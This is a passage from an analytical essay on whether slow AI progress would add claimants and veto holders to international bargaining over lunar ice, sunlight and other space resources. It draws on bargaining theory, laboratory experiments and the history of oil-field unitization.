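These companies depend heavily on NASA. In June 2026 it agreed to pay Firefly, Intuitive Machines and Astrobotic a total of $600 million for four moon landings (Kovac 2026, *NASA unveils four new missions to help make its ambitious moon base*). A company that relies on such contracts is unlikely to defy the United States over an allocation.

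Companies that want to mine have flown even less. AstroForge, which hopes to extract platinum-group metals from asteroids, put a small test refinery into Earth orbit in 2023 but could not get it working. In February 2025 it launched a probe towards an asteroid and soon lost contact with it. Interlune wants to bring back helium-3, a rare gas useful for cooling quantum computers, and booked a place for a camera on Astrobotic's Griffin-1, one of the four landers that had not launched by October 2026. Karman+ has aimed to launch its first asteroid mission in 2027.

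Only government missions have brought back asteroid samples so far. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 122 grams. Both were scientific missions, and a mine would have to move millions of times as much material.

Slower AI progress also gives companies more time to fail. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, the best-known asteroid-mining companies of the 2010s, ran short of money and sold themselves to other companies by early 2019 without having reached an asteroid. If commercial mining stays unprofitable for another twenty years, many of today's firms will probably disappear too, and counting every company ever founded would overstate how many will take part in the bargaining.

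National laws make it easier to start such a company. A 2015 US law entitles citizens to possess, own, transport, use and sell the space resources they obtain, in line with applicable law and the country's international obligations. Luxembourg's 2017 law lets people own space resources and lets companies based there apply for permission to mine them. Foreign investors whose own countries have no such law can therefore set up in Luxembourg. Ari's *Race for Space Law* also lists Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Liechtenstein among the countries that guarantee property rights in space resources.

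In 2022, Japan used its space resources law to license ispace to collect lunar soil and sell it to NASA for $5,000. The lander crashed the following April, so the sale didn't happen. But the licence shows that a small company can gain legal standing before it has any material to sell.

Each of these laws settles who owns the material only within one country's legal system. The laws do not reserve a site, and a government that rejects the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty need not recognise the ownership they grant. Two companies with licences from different countries could both have permission to dig in the same crater. More such laws therefore add claimants without providing a rule for choosing between them.

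### Newcomers that rely on AI

AI already helps with some space exploration work. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center use generative design software to shape structural parts. They specify what a part must connect to and what forces it must bear, and the software proposes a shape within an hour or two. NASA has said that these parts can weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones and that a prototype can be ready in as little as a week.

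AI also reduces the work of operating machines far from Earth. NASA's Perseverance rover steered itself for 88% of the distance it drove in its first Martian year. In December 2025 it drove two routes, about 450 metres in all, that a generative AI model had planned from orbital images, a job human planners normally do. A state with few experienced operators could benefit more from such tools than NASA does.

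But NASA is the most experienced space agency in the world, so these cases show that AI can save an established agency time, not that it can help a newcomer enter. A lighter bracket or a quicker route plan also doesn't make a mission cheap, because someone still has to build the engines, test them until they are reliable and pay for the launch. Governments also restrict exports of rocket technology because it can be used in missiles. So far, cheap launches and purchased parts have helped newcomers more than AI has.

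That could change quickly if AI becomes able to do most engineering and run factories. Newcomers would then need good models, and they would probably have access to them. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so no foreign company can cut off a user who already has a copy. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The true gap is somewhat longer, because developers often use their newest systems internally before releasing them.

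If industrial capacity doubled every year, a follower six months behind would still have about 71% of the leader's capacity. But a good model is of limited use without the computers to run many copies of it and the machines to build what it designs. Negele and colleagues find that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, even though its companies' models are less than a year behind. A newcomer could therefore know nearly everything the leader knows and still build far less.

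### Claims that need no capability

Some claimants have no rockets. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth as fast as the Earth turns, so it stays over the same spot. This geostationary orbit is useful for communications, but it has limited room. In December 1976, representatives of eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the orbit above their territories.

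The Bogotá Declaration argued that the geostationary orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. It also argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation did not apply, because countries had not agreed where outer space begins. None of the eight signatories could launch a satellite to that orbit, though Indonesia owned one that an American rocket had put there five months earlier.

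Other governments rejected the claim and kept launching satellites without asking permission, and the equatorial countries had no way to stop them. They did gain some wording in 1982, when members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbits, agreed that rules for sharing the orbit should take account of particular countries' geographical situation. Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country.

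The first geostationary satellite went up in 1964, twelve years before the Bogotá Declaration. The equatorial countries needed time to see that the orbit was valuable, find others with the same interest and agree on an argument. With only two or even ten years to make a claim, they would not have finished. Slow AI progress therefore adds claims of this kind even if no technology spreads.

Asteroids are not above any country's territory, so countries without rockets would need an argument that doesn't rest on territory. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty already gives them one, because it says the use of space shall benefit all countries. Every state can use this argument today, so the number of states limits how many claimants it can add. Slower AI progress would lead more of the world's roughly 200 states to press their claims but would create few new states, whereas the number of companies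 could keep growing.

### Does slow progress spread capability?

Slow progress has done little to spread power in space launch. In 2024, nearly seventy years after the first satellite, SpaceX made about half of the world's roughly 260 orbital launch attempts, and Chinese rockets made about a quarter. SpaceX pulled ahead because it learned to land and reuse its boosters. Competitors have had roughly a decade to copy that, and many have tried, but none has come close to its launch rate.

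Computing power is similarly unequal. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Chip manufacturing became more concentrated over two decades of fairly steady progress. Around 2001, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips. By the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left, because each generation of factories cost more than the last and fewer companies could afford to build them. Space industry could also become concentrated if each step, from landing to mining to building factories, costs much more than the one before. It would become less concentrated if self-copying machines made factories cheap.

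Growth can also speed up during a slow takeoff. If a follower stays exactly one year behind a leader whose industry doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, the follower has 84% of the leader's capacity at the end of the first doubling, 71% at the end of the second and 50% at the end of the third. Such a takeoff could bring many claimants into the talks and then leave most of them behind before the window closes.

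Slow AI progress seems to spread knowledge, legal standing and diplomatic interest quite reliably, but it is much less likely to spread the launchers, chips and factories that a state needs to take space resources for itself.

### Which newcomers could hold a veto

To hold a veto over the use of icy craters at the lunar south pole, a state needs only to be able to land there and keep a machine working. The United States and China are the obvious veto holders. India and Japan are the most likely to join them, since both have landed on the Moon and launch their own rockets, and they plan to look for polar ice together. Russia and the European countries also have rockets and could follow if they funded the missions. Given a few more years, several more states could gain vetoes, even without help from AI.

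Sunlight is different because one collector hardly affects anyone else. A state would need a lot of industry to take a noticeable share, and a late starter could build that much only if growth were slow. But a collector at half the distance from the Sun catches four times as much light, which it takes from collectors further out. A latecomer able to build in the intense heat close to the Sun could do more harm than the size of its industry suggests.

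A state might also gain a veto by being able to destroy what others build. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests. Attacking a mine on the Moon would be harder, but would still take much less industry than running one. An agreement that left out such a state might be worth little to the others, so the number of states with a veto could grow faster than the number that mine.

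Most companies would add to the number of claimants but not to the number of independent bargainers, because they need their government's authorisation and a small mining firm has little leverage to resist it. SpaceX is an exception because the United States depends on it for so many launches. It could hardly mine against the US government's wishes, but it might persuade the government to refuse a deal.

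For now, most signatories of the Artemis Accords and most partners in the Chinese-Russian lunar station also add to the number of claimants but not to the number that can block a deal, because any veto they have applies only in COPUOS.

A few richer states, such as the United Arab Emirates, fall in between. The UAE has a space mining law, plenty of money and large plans for AI data centres. It has sent a probe to Mars on a Japanese rocket, and it lost a small lunar rover when ispace's first lander crashed. It has no orbital rocket of its own, so today its suppliers could keep it off the Moon by refusing to launch its spacecraft. If American, Chinese, Indian and European launch providers all competed for its business, no single supplier could do that, and the UAE could become a veto holder without building a rocket.

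## Why more parties can block an agreement

An agreement that needs everyone's consent becomes harder to reach as more parties join, even if each party is very likely to accept. Suppose each has a 2% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all accept is then 96% with two parties, 82% with ten, and only 13% with a hundred. For a hundred parties to have a 90% chance of unanimous agreement, each one's chance of refusing would have to fall to about 0.1%.

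COPUOS decides by consensus and has more than a hundred members, so it is roughly in the last of these situations. A pact among the states able to work at the lunar south pole would need far fewer signatures. If the number of veto holders rose from two to ten, the arithmetic alone would lower the chance of agreement by 14 percentage points, a significant drop that would still leave agreement possible.

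The number of pairs grows faster than the number of parties. Two parties form one pair, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. The work of writing a treaty grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because a chair can draft one text and ask each delegation for its objections. The number of pairs matters more for safety zones, where each operator may have to work out terms with every neighbour.

States also don't decide independently. Members of the European Union usually coordinate their positions, and many developing countries negotiate together as the Group of 77. If a hundred states formed five blocs, and each bloc had a 2% chance of refusing, all five would accept 90% of the time. But a bloc may be harder to satisfy than a single state, because its members must first agree on a position and each risks less by refusing as part of a group. If each bloc had a 10% chance of refusing, all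 five would accept only 59% of the time.

The 2% figure is also an assumption. A party's willingness to accept depends on what the others offer it, what it thinks they would give up for its consent, and what it can gain by waiting.

### When nobody knows what the others want

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Only the party itself knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. They prove that the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile decision falls toward zero as the number of parties grows.

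Suppose some states are considering a satellite network to monitor mining, at a cost of $10 million per state. Each state's benefit is equally likely to be any amount from $5 million to $25 million, and only that state knows the figure. The average benefit is $15 million, so a large group would almost certainly gain from building the network. If the states split the cost equally, each accepts when its benefit is above $10 million, which happens 75% of the time. Two states both accept 56% of the time, ten all accept 6% of the time, and a hundred practically never do.

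Charging keen states more than reluctant ones gives every state a reason to seem reluctant. In a group of two, a state that understates its benefit runs a serious risk of blocking the project. In a group of a hundred, one state's answer will hardly ever decide the outcome, so each state might as well claim to gain only $5 million. If they all do that, they offer $500 million towards a project that costs $1 billion. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everybody knows that the group would gain from agreeing, yet the probability of agreement falls to zero as the group grows.

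The proof assumes that the valuations are independent, so knowing one party's valuation doesn't help predict another's. For space resources this is only partly true. A rich ice deposit or cheaper launches would make a mining agreement more valuable to everyone. But governments also have private reasons to value a deal more or less, such as military plans or a confidential estimate of when their AI will be able to run a factory.

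The problem also goes away if every state is sure to gain enough from an agreement. If even the least interested state in the example gained $12 million, all of them would accept an equal split. A fast takeoff could have this effect, because a state that lost the race would lose nearly everything. In a slow takeoff, a state can more plausibly claim that it would be fine without an agreement.

### Three parties are harder to predict than two

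In a standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and the prize shrinks each time a proposal is refused. This game has only one outcome in which neither side relies on empty threats, as Okbay (2012) explains in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*. If each refusal shrinks the prize by a tenth, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other party 47%. The second party accepts because it could get no more by refusing and making its own proposal.

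Adding a third party changes this. Avner Shaked, María Herrero and John Sutton studied the problem in the 1980s. Okbay, drawing on Shaked's work, reports that when three or more parties must all agree and are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Suppose three powers are dividing 100 points, and everyone expects the third to get 80 and the others 10 each. The first power would prefer an equal split and could propose one. But everyone also expects any power that rejects an unexpected proposal to get all 100 points in the next round. Delay reduces the value of those points to 90, so one of the other powers would reject its 33. The first power foresees this and proposes the unequal division. The same threat deters the other powers from making unexpected moves in later rounds.

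For a promised reward to block an agreement, at least one responder must prefer it to the proposer's offer. With three parties, the proposer can't give both responders more than half of the prize, so the promised reward works if waiting a round reduces its value by less than half. With eleven parties, the proposer can't give all ten responders more than a tenth each, so waiting could reduce the reward's value by almost nine-tenths. In larger groups, theory therefore stops predicting a single division even when the parties are much less patient.

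The parties could still agree at once on any of these divisions if they all expected the same one. But if one party expects 40 points and another expects 70, each may think the other is being unreasonable, and the model can't show that either is wrong.

The result depends on parties rewarding and punishing each other for what happened in earlier rounds. If they treat every round alike, the model again predicts a single division. It also does so if a party that likes its share can take it and leave while the others go on bargaining. States could perhaps divide craters this way, but a limit on solar collectors would protect nobody until every state able to build a swarm had accepted it.

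### Majority rule and the parties it leaves out

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a group in which each member bargains for its own district. A member chosen at random proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the process starts again with less to divide.

If seven members divide a prize by majority vote and the prize halves after each failed vote, a member who waits for the next round can expect a seventh of half the prize, or about 7%. The proposer therefore offers three members slightly more than that, gives the other three nothing and keeps the rest. If the offer is 8% each, the proposer keeps 76% and the proposal passes immediately.

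In this simple version, the parties agree just as quickly under unanimity as under majority rule. The proposer has to give each of the six others 8% and still keeps 52%. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) point out in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that standard models of this kind predict no delay under either rule, whatever the number of parties. Majority rule is faster only if something else in the bargaining causes delay.

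One such cause is that a party whose consent is essential can announce that it will reject anything below a certain share, and then argue that it cannot back down. Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of Turkey's public statements in 2022 before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. In their model, each party may make such an announcement before every round. Each announcement holds with a fixed probability; otherwise the party finds an excuse to drop it.

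Suppose every party vows to reject any offer below 30 points out of 100, and each vow has a 50% chance of holding. No proposal can satisfy four such vows, because together they require 120 points. In a group of five, the vows of all four parties other than the proposer hold about 6% of the time. In a group of ten, at least four of the other nine vows hold about 75% of the time. Parties in a larger group would probably demand less than 30 points each, but Miettinen and Vanberg find that delay under unanimity still gets worse as the number of parties grows, even when the parties choose their own demands.

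In this model, the delay disappears if an agreement can pass with one party against it. A party that demands too much then risks being left out, so all parties moderate their demands. The paper suggests that unanimity does the most harm when there are many parties and sessions are far apart. COPUOS, for example, meets in full session only once a year.

Majority rule makes agreement easier only if the result binds the outvoted parties or they can do little to undermine it. It would not stop a state that can land in a disputed crater from blocking an agreement.

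### Group size in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested Baron and Ferejohn's game on 101 students at Oxford. The students bargained anonymously by computer in groups of three or seven, over £20 or £50. Each failed vote halved the money. They played 15 times, with new groups each time. Some sessions used majority rule and others required unanimity.

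| Group and rule | Share the model predicts the proposer will keep | Average share proposers asked for | First proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 83% | 40% | 88% |
| Seven, majority | 76% | 25% | 75% |
| Three, unanimity | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Seven, unanimity | 52% | 18% | 67% |

Larger groups rejected proposals more often under both rules, and unanimity led to more rejections than majority rule at both sizes. But the effect of size was modest. Under unanimity, the share of proposals that passed fell by only 7 percentage points when the number of people the proposer had to persuade rose from two to six. Contrary to Miller and Vanberg's expectation, unanimity did no more harm in larger groups than in smaller ones.

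The researchers had also expected individuals to act tougher in larger groups. But when agreement had to be unanimous, students offered less than an equal share accepted 57% of the time in groups of three and 75% of the time in groups of seven. Proposers did become greedier, though, asking for 7% more than an equal share in the small groups and 28% more in the large ones.

Assuming that people refuse independently can overstate how often proposals will be blocked. In the groups of seven that required unanimity, students accepted 91% of other people's proposals. If the six students other than the proposer had decided independently, all six would have accepted 57% of the time, but 67% of proposals passed. Refusals clustered on the same proposals, presumably because some looked unfair to several people.

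When agreement had to be unanimous, most students proposed a nearly equal split, which gave them an obvious answer to the question that the theory of three-party bargaining leaves open. States would find it harder to agree on an obvious split, because an equal split among governments favours small countries, a split by population favours India and China, and a split by launch capacity favours the United States.

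The students also lost much more from delay than governments do, since governments lose almost nothing from another year without a treaty. Miller and Vanberg cite an earlier experiment in which proposals failed more often when delay cost nothing. But groups of three agreed about equally often whether delay cost them a tenth of the prize or half of it, so even a small loss may be enough to encourage agreement.

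Under majority rule, students learned to leave people out. In the groups of seven, 45% of proposals gave money to only four people and 42% gave some to everyone. The four-person proposals were twice as common in the last period as in the first. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found a similar shift in an experiment where members had to vote on a proposal without amending it. When members could amend it, they took longer to agree and divided the money more equally. Diplomats can usually propose amendments, so their talks will probably be slower and leave fewer parties out entirely.

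### Large groups that bargain well

Larger groups do not always do worse at bargaining. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, tested the Coase theorem in groups of up to twenty. The theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach the outcome with the largest total gain, whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

McAdams (1998) reviews these experiments and the earlier two-person version. In that version, one person, the controller, could choose any row from a chart of payments. One row paid the controller $11 and the other person nothing. Another paid the controller $4 and the other person $10, which was $3 more in total. The two talked face to face and could sign a form to share the money differently, so both could gain if the controller chose the larger total.

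The 1986 experiments used groups of three, four, ten and twenty. Participants chose the largest total in 93% of 445 decisions, and in 98% of the decisions made by groups of ten and twenty. Hiding other people's payments made little difference. Groups found the best outcome 94% of the time with full information and 91% of the time with limited information.

These results are good evidence that many parties can reach a deal under very favourable conditions. The experimenters brought everyone into one room, invited them to bargain and paid out whatever they agreed. McAdams points out that in real disputes people may never start bargaining, and that some may pretend not to be interested in meeting. Governments bargaining over space would also have to enforce the deal themselves.

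An earlier experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer more closely resembles a negotiation with several vetoes. In groups of three where each person saw only their own payments, 19 of 21 groups chose the best outcome when one person was in control. When two people shared control and the lower of their two chosen numbers decided the payments, only 9 of 15 groups did. The groups were the same size, but either controller could now spoil the result. The samples are small, but they suggest that an extra veto holder can harm the outcome more than an extra claimant.

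Negotiators can also leave gains unclaimed when they have many issues to settle. McAdams describes an experiment by Stewart Schwab in which students negotiated labour contracts covering wages, holidays, noise and the employer's right to move work elsewhere. Only two sides were bargaining, yet just 20% of the 108 contracts captured all the possible gains. A treaty that covered mining sites, safety zones, revenue and sunlight would be at least as complicated. However, the students bargained for grades instead of money, so they may not have tried as hard.

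With three or more parties, some of them may also do better by leaving the group. Suppose three powers would gain 100 points by working together, but any two could gain 80 without the third. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair must get at least 80 points. Adding up the three pairs gives 240, which counts each power twice, so the three powers need at least 120 points in total. Only 100 are available, so under any agreement some pair could gain by leaving. If a pair could gain only 60, the three powers would need only 90 points in total, and an equal split of the 100 would give no pair a reason to leave.

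In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup wants to break away from. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* finds that bargaining depends heavily on whether a core exists, and links inefficient outcomes and endless rival offers to games with unclear property rights and no core. Rights to the Moon are unclear. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) finds that a lack of property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency, but it studied bargaining between two people, neither of whom could make a deal with anyone else. Unclear rights might therefore be less of a threat to a treaty between the United States and China than to one among five powers, which could form ten different pairs.

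### Oil fields and the right to what you extract

American oil companies once worked under a rule much like the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty. A company owned oil from a shared reservoir only once it had pumped it out. Each company pumped as fast as it could, partly to draw oil from under its neighbours' land, and the falling pressure trapped much of the remaining oil underground. The Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated in the 1920s that competitive pumping recovered 20–25% of a field's oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85–90%.

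The best solution was unitization, in which one company runs the whole oil field and the others share the profits. But by 1947, companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields (Libecap and Wiggins 1984, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*). More often, they tried to agree on limits to each company's output.

Libecap and Wiggins compare five large oil fields discovered in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1930. For each field, they calculate how many equal-sized companies would give the same concentration of wells. A field with one giant company and several tiny ones counts as having little more than one company.

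| Field | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies | Private agreement on output | What made companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Within two months | The private agreement |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Within one month | The private agreement at first, then state regulation, with violations |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | None | State regulation |
| Seminole | 14.0 | None | State regulation |
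| East Texas | 64.6 | None | Troops in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

Five fields are a small sample, but drilling cost and production explain the results less well. Drilling was cheapest at Yates and East Texas, which had opposite results. Oklahoma City and East Texas produced the most, but only Oklahoma City had an early agreement.

Two of the fields show that newcomers did less harm to an agreement where a few large companies still controlled most of the production. At Oklahoma City, drilling spread into the city, where plots were small. Between December 1929 and February 1932, the number of companies rose by 57, and 45 of the newcomers had fewer than five wells each. The private agreement broke down, and the larger companies asked the state to intervene. At Yates, the number of companies rose from 6 to 20 within a year, but the largest still owned 35% of the wells and the agreement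 held.

Small companies often opposed limits on production because they profited by draining oil from under their neighbours' land. In East Texas, seven of them with 94 acres in total produced about 500 barrels per acre a day, while the field averaged 10. To win such companies over, regulators gave each well its own quota, so a company could raise its share by drilling more wells. This led to some 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas at $26,000 each, or about $600 million in total. Concessions made to win the consent of many parties can therefore make a deal worse as well as slower. A treaty that gave each state a share of lunar ice for every lander it operated would encourage the same kind of waste.

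Private knowledge made unitization especially difficult. Each company had its own data on the rock beneath its land and its own view of what the oil was worth. In talks over the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compares three states with different rules. Texas required every company to consent, while Oklahoma let companies with 63% of the land force the rest to join. Both states allowed unitization only after companies had developed the field. Wyoming's oil was mostly on federal land, where the government encouraged companies to agree before they drilled.

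By 1975, fully unitized fields produced 82% of Wyoming's oil, 38% of Oklahoma's and 20% of Texas's. In Oklahoma, 51% of a sample of 261 unitized fields had gone ahead without everyone's approval. Under a unanimity rule, some objectors might eventually have given in, but they could also have asked for a higher price.

In Wyoming, the federal government also earned royalties from the oil and offered longer leases to companies that agreed, but those advantages don't seem to explain the whole difference. On older federal fields, where companies had found oil before they tried to unitize, talks dragged on or broke down much as they did in Texas. Companies agreed more easily when none of them knew whose land held the most oil.

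The comparison between oil fields and space is closest for sunlight, because a collector near the Sun takes light from those further out, much as a well drains oil from under a neighbour's land. Ice stays where it is, so states would mostly compete to reach a site first. States can also trade favours on other subjects, which a small oil company could not do. But nobody could send troops to make a nuclear power comply, as the governor of Texas did with oil producers in East Texas when regulators and courts were not enough.

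Wyoming's experience is a reason to settle the rules for lunar ice before prospectors know where it is. Nobody has yet drilled into the ice at the Moon's south pole, so governments are still roughly in the position of companies that have leased land but not yet found oil. If AI progress is slow, governments have more years to reach an agreement, but landers also have more years to locate the ice first. As the oil companies learned more about their fields, their arguments over who had the best land eventually faded, but usually only after they had pumped out much of the oil.

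## Why more parties can make an agreement worth more

More claimants make an agreement harder to reach, but they also increase the losses from not having one. In East Texas, so many companies shared the oil field that they couldn't limit output by themselves, and their number also contributed to the wasteful drilling. A good agreement would probably have saved less in a field with only two or three companies.

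### What rivals waste in a contest

Economists often model this kind of waste as a Tullock contest, in which rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Losers don't get their money back. In space, rivals might spend on landers sent early to occupy a site, factories built sooner than anyone needs them, or weapons.

Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and total spending is *X*, it expects to gain *Vx*/*X* − *x*. It keeps spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so *X* = *nx* and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². The lecture notes *Rent-seeking and Tullock’s model* reach the same result. Together the rivals spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and each has *V*/*n*² left on average.

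If they split the prize equally instead, each gets *V*/*n* and spends nothing, so its gain from the deal is what it would have spent on the contest. The table shows the results for a prize of 100.

| Rivals | Total spent on the contest | Average result for each rival | Equal share | Each party's gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 98 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.96 |

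Before negotiating costs, the total surplus rises with the number of rivals, but each party's share shrinks. If negotiating costs each party 5, a deal leaves two parties 20 better off each and ten parties 4 better off each, but fifty parties about 3 worse off each. Each party gains from a deal only if there are 18 or fewer parties. After negotiating costs, the total gain is 40 with two parties, peaks at 55 with four or five, and falls back to 40 with ten.

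If the prize were 10,000, the same negotiating cost would allow a deal among nearly 2,000 parties. This cost is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the prize is small, such as a few craters, or when governments doubt that a bigger one exists.

These figures are based on a given number of rivals. If anyone may join by paying a fixed cost, such as the cost of developing a lander, rivals keep joining until the expected gain from the contest only just covers that cost. When joining costs 25, two rivals enter, and they spend 50 on entry and 50 on the contest. When it costs 1, ten enter, and they spend 10 on entry and 90 on the contest. In both cases, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. Cheaper rockets and better AI would therefore bring in more rivals without increasing the total waste. A deal would save the most if the parties signed it before paying to enter.

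Overconfidence is more dangerous in larger groups. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence reduces spending when the factor by which rivals overrate their own efforts is larger than *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of rivals. With two rivals, any overconfidence reduces spending, because each thinks it can win by spending less. But if each of ten rivals believes its spending is twice as effective as it really is, the basic model implies that they spend about 149 in total on a prize of 100.

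Actual contests often seem less wasteful than the theory predicts. Dickson et al. explain this by assuming that each extra unit of a prize is worth less. Rivals then spend less than the standard prediction when the prize is large and more when it is small. This fits laboratory contests, where people play for small sums and routinely overspend. Leppälä (2021), in *A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest*, suggests instead that several groups can share the winnings, but finds that this increases total spending. For a prize as large as the Sun's output, the 90 and 98 in the table may be too high. Some of the rockets and factories would also have other uses.

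### Sharing the risk among many contenders

The contest model treats 10 points as ten times as good as 1. The example from Forethought instead assumes logarithmic values, with 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser. The example can be extended to *n* equal contenders, each with a 1/*n* chance of winning. Each contender values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 10,000^(1/*n*) units, while an equal share is 10,000/*n*.

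| Contenders | Value of the gamble to each | Equal share | Share divided by gamble | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 9,800 |
| 4 | 10 | 2,500 | 250 | 9,960 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1,111 | 399 | 9,975 |
| 70 | 1.14 | 143 | 125 | 9,920 |

When the number of contenders rises from two to four, the equal share halves, but the gamble loses nine-tenths of its value. From nine contenders to seventy, the share falls by almost seven-eighths, while the gamble's value falls only from 2.8 to 1.14. That value can't fall below 1, because even a loser keeps that much. The ratio of the equal share to the gamble's value peaks where *n*, the number of contenders, is close to the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is about 9.2.

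With logarithmic values, this ratio measures how much a party gains from the deal by its own standards. Each of nine contenders therefore gains more than each of two would, even though it receives less than a quarter as much. In the contest model, each party's gain shrinks as soon as contenders are added, whereas in this model the ratio doesn't fall back to 50 until there are about 190 contenders, roughly the number of states in the world. Extra contenders mostly make each party keener to settle. They hardly change the total surplus, since a deal between two contenders already captures 98% of the resources.

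As with two powers, slow progress probably makes a deal less valuable as insurance, because it leaves losers with more. If a loser kept 100 units instead of 1, an equal share would be worth 5 times the gamble with two contenders, about 8 times with four or five, and 4 times with twenty.

Most newcomers would also have a much smaller chance of winning than the leaders. Suppose two powers each have a 45% chance and ten newcomers have 1% each. The surplus is then about 9,863 units, only 63 more than with two equal powers and no newcomers. Each newcomer would gain from any offer above 1.1 units, so the two powers could in principle get its consent with a very small offer, though it might hold out for more.

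A larger group also offers more trading partners. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants resources mostly if a particular moral theory is correct, and the theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Trading with one equally rich partner could at most double the person's holdings in that case, while trading in a large market of people who mostly don't share this concern could multiply them by up to ten. A state that wanted resources mainly if large-scale space industry proved possible could make similar trades.

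Forethought adds that a deal could benefit people who have no part in it. If as few as two political systems survive, people can compare them and perhaps leave one for the other. A single victorious autocrat could prevent this.

### Fear that a rival will gain more

A government may reject a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that this concern obstructs cooperation between two states but argues that it matters much less when there are more than two.

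Suppose a deal gives one state 3 points and its partner 5, and the first state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other states. If the partner is the only other state, the first state would fall 2 points behind, so it refuses. If eight more states stay outside the deal and gain nothing, the average gain of the other nine is about 0.6, so the first state would move ahead by about 2.4 points and accepts.

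This works less well for a treaty that everyone joins. If all ten states sign and the other nine gain 5 points each, the first state is 2 points behind again. It also works less well when one rival matters much more than the rest, as China does to the United States. If the first state gave its partner four-fifths of the weight in the comparison, the partner's 5 points would count as 4, and the deal would again look like a loss. Snidal acknowledges that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are most central.

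In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) objects that states compare percentage gains and that new states now come from the breakup of old ones. On those assumptions, concern about relative gains can continue to inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows. Percentage comparisons matter more for space than breakup does, because most newcomers there would be existing states and companies that catch up. If a power with 100 units and a newcomer with 10 each receive 10 more, the power grows by 10% while the newcomer doubles. A leading power might therefore resist equal shares even if no single newcomer threatened it.

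### Whether companies want agreed ownership

Companies may support an agreement because investors are reluctant to pay for a mine that someone else could take over. But a company that expects to arrive first may prefer a rule of first possession, under which the first to take an unowned thing becomes its owner.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* shows how giving land to whoever settles it first can destroy the value of what people are competing for. In its example, farmers in the east earn 200 a year from their labour and equipment. What they could earn on an empty plot in the west rises by 10 each year and will eventually reach 200. It would be best to leave the plot empty until then. But one farmer would accept 190 the year before to secure the land, another would accept 180 the year before that, and so on. If they discount the future by 10% a year, someone settles ten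 years early, when the early losses cancel out all the later gains.

Haddock mentions the Moon as a possible future site for commercial mining, and argues that first possession is especially wasteful for resources that people can identify in advance. First possession makes more sense for inventions, which nobody can describe until someone has made them.

Two identical farmers racing for a plot are enough to waste all of its value, so adding a third makes no difference. *Property Rights and Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli 2004) explains that the gap between the fastest claimant and the next matters more in such a race than the number of claimants. If the second-fastest farmer would give up 250 a year by moving, they would settle no more than five years early. The leader could wait until just before then and keep about 80% of the plot's potential value. Slow AI progress tends to keep followers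 close behind the leader, which would make a race more wasteful and an agreement more valuable.

Lueck and Miceli also describe models in which rivals who know each other's costs don't race, because the slower ones see that they would lose. Secrecy about AI and rockets could therefore add to the waste from racing.

The type of waste depends on what the first arrival gets. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, argues that owning a whole resource encourages a race to claim it, while owning only what one extracts encourages overuse. Under the American reading of the Outer Space Treaty, a company owns the ice it extracts but not the crater, so the main risk would be hasty extraction. Long-lasting safety zones would bring back the race for sites. Payload's *The Policy Questions Facing a Lunar Economy* (2025) notes that the Artemis Accords don't specify which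 operations a zone covers or how its size and duration should vary between missions.

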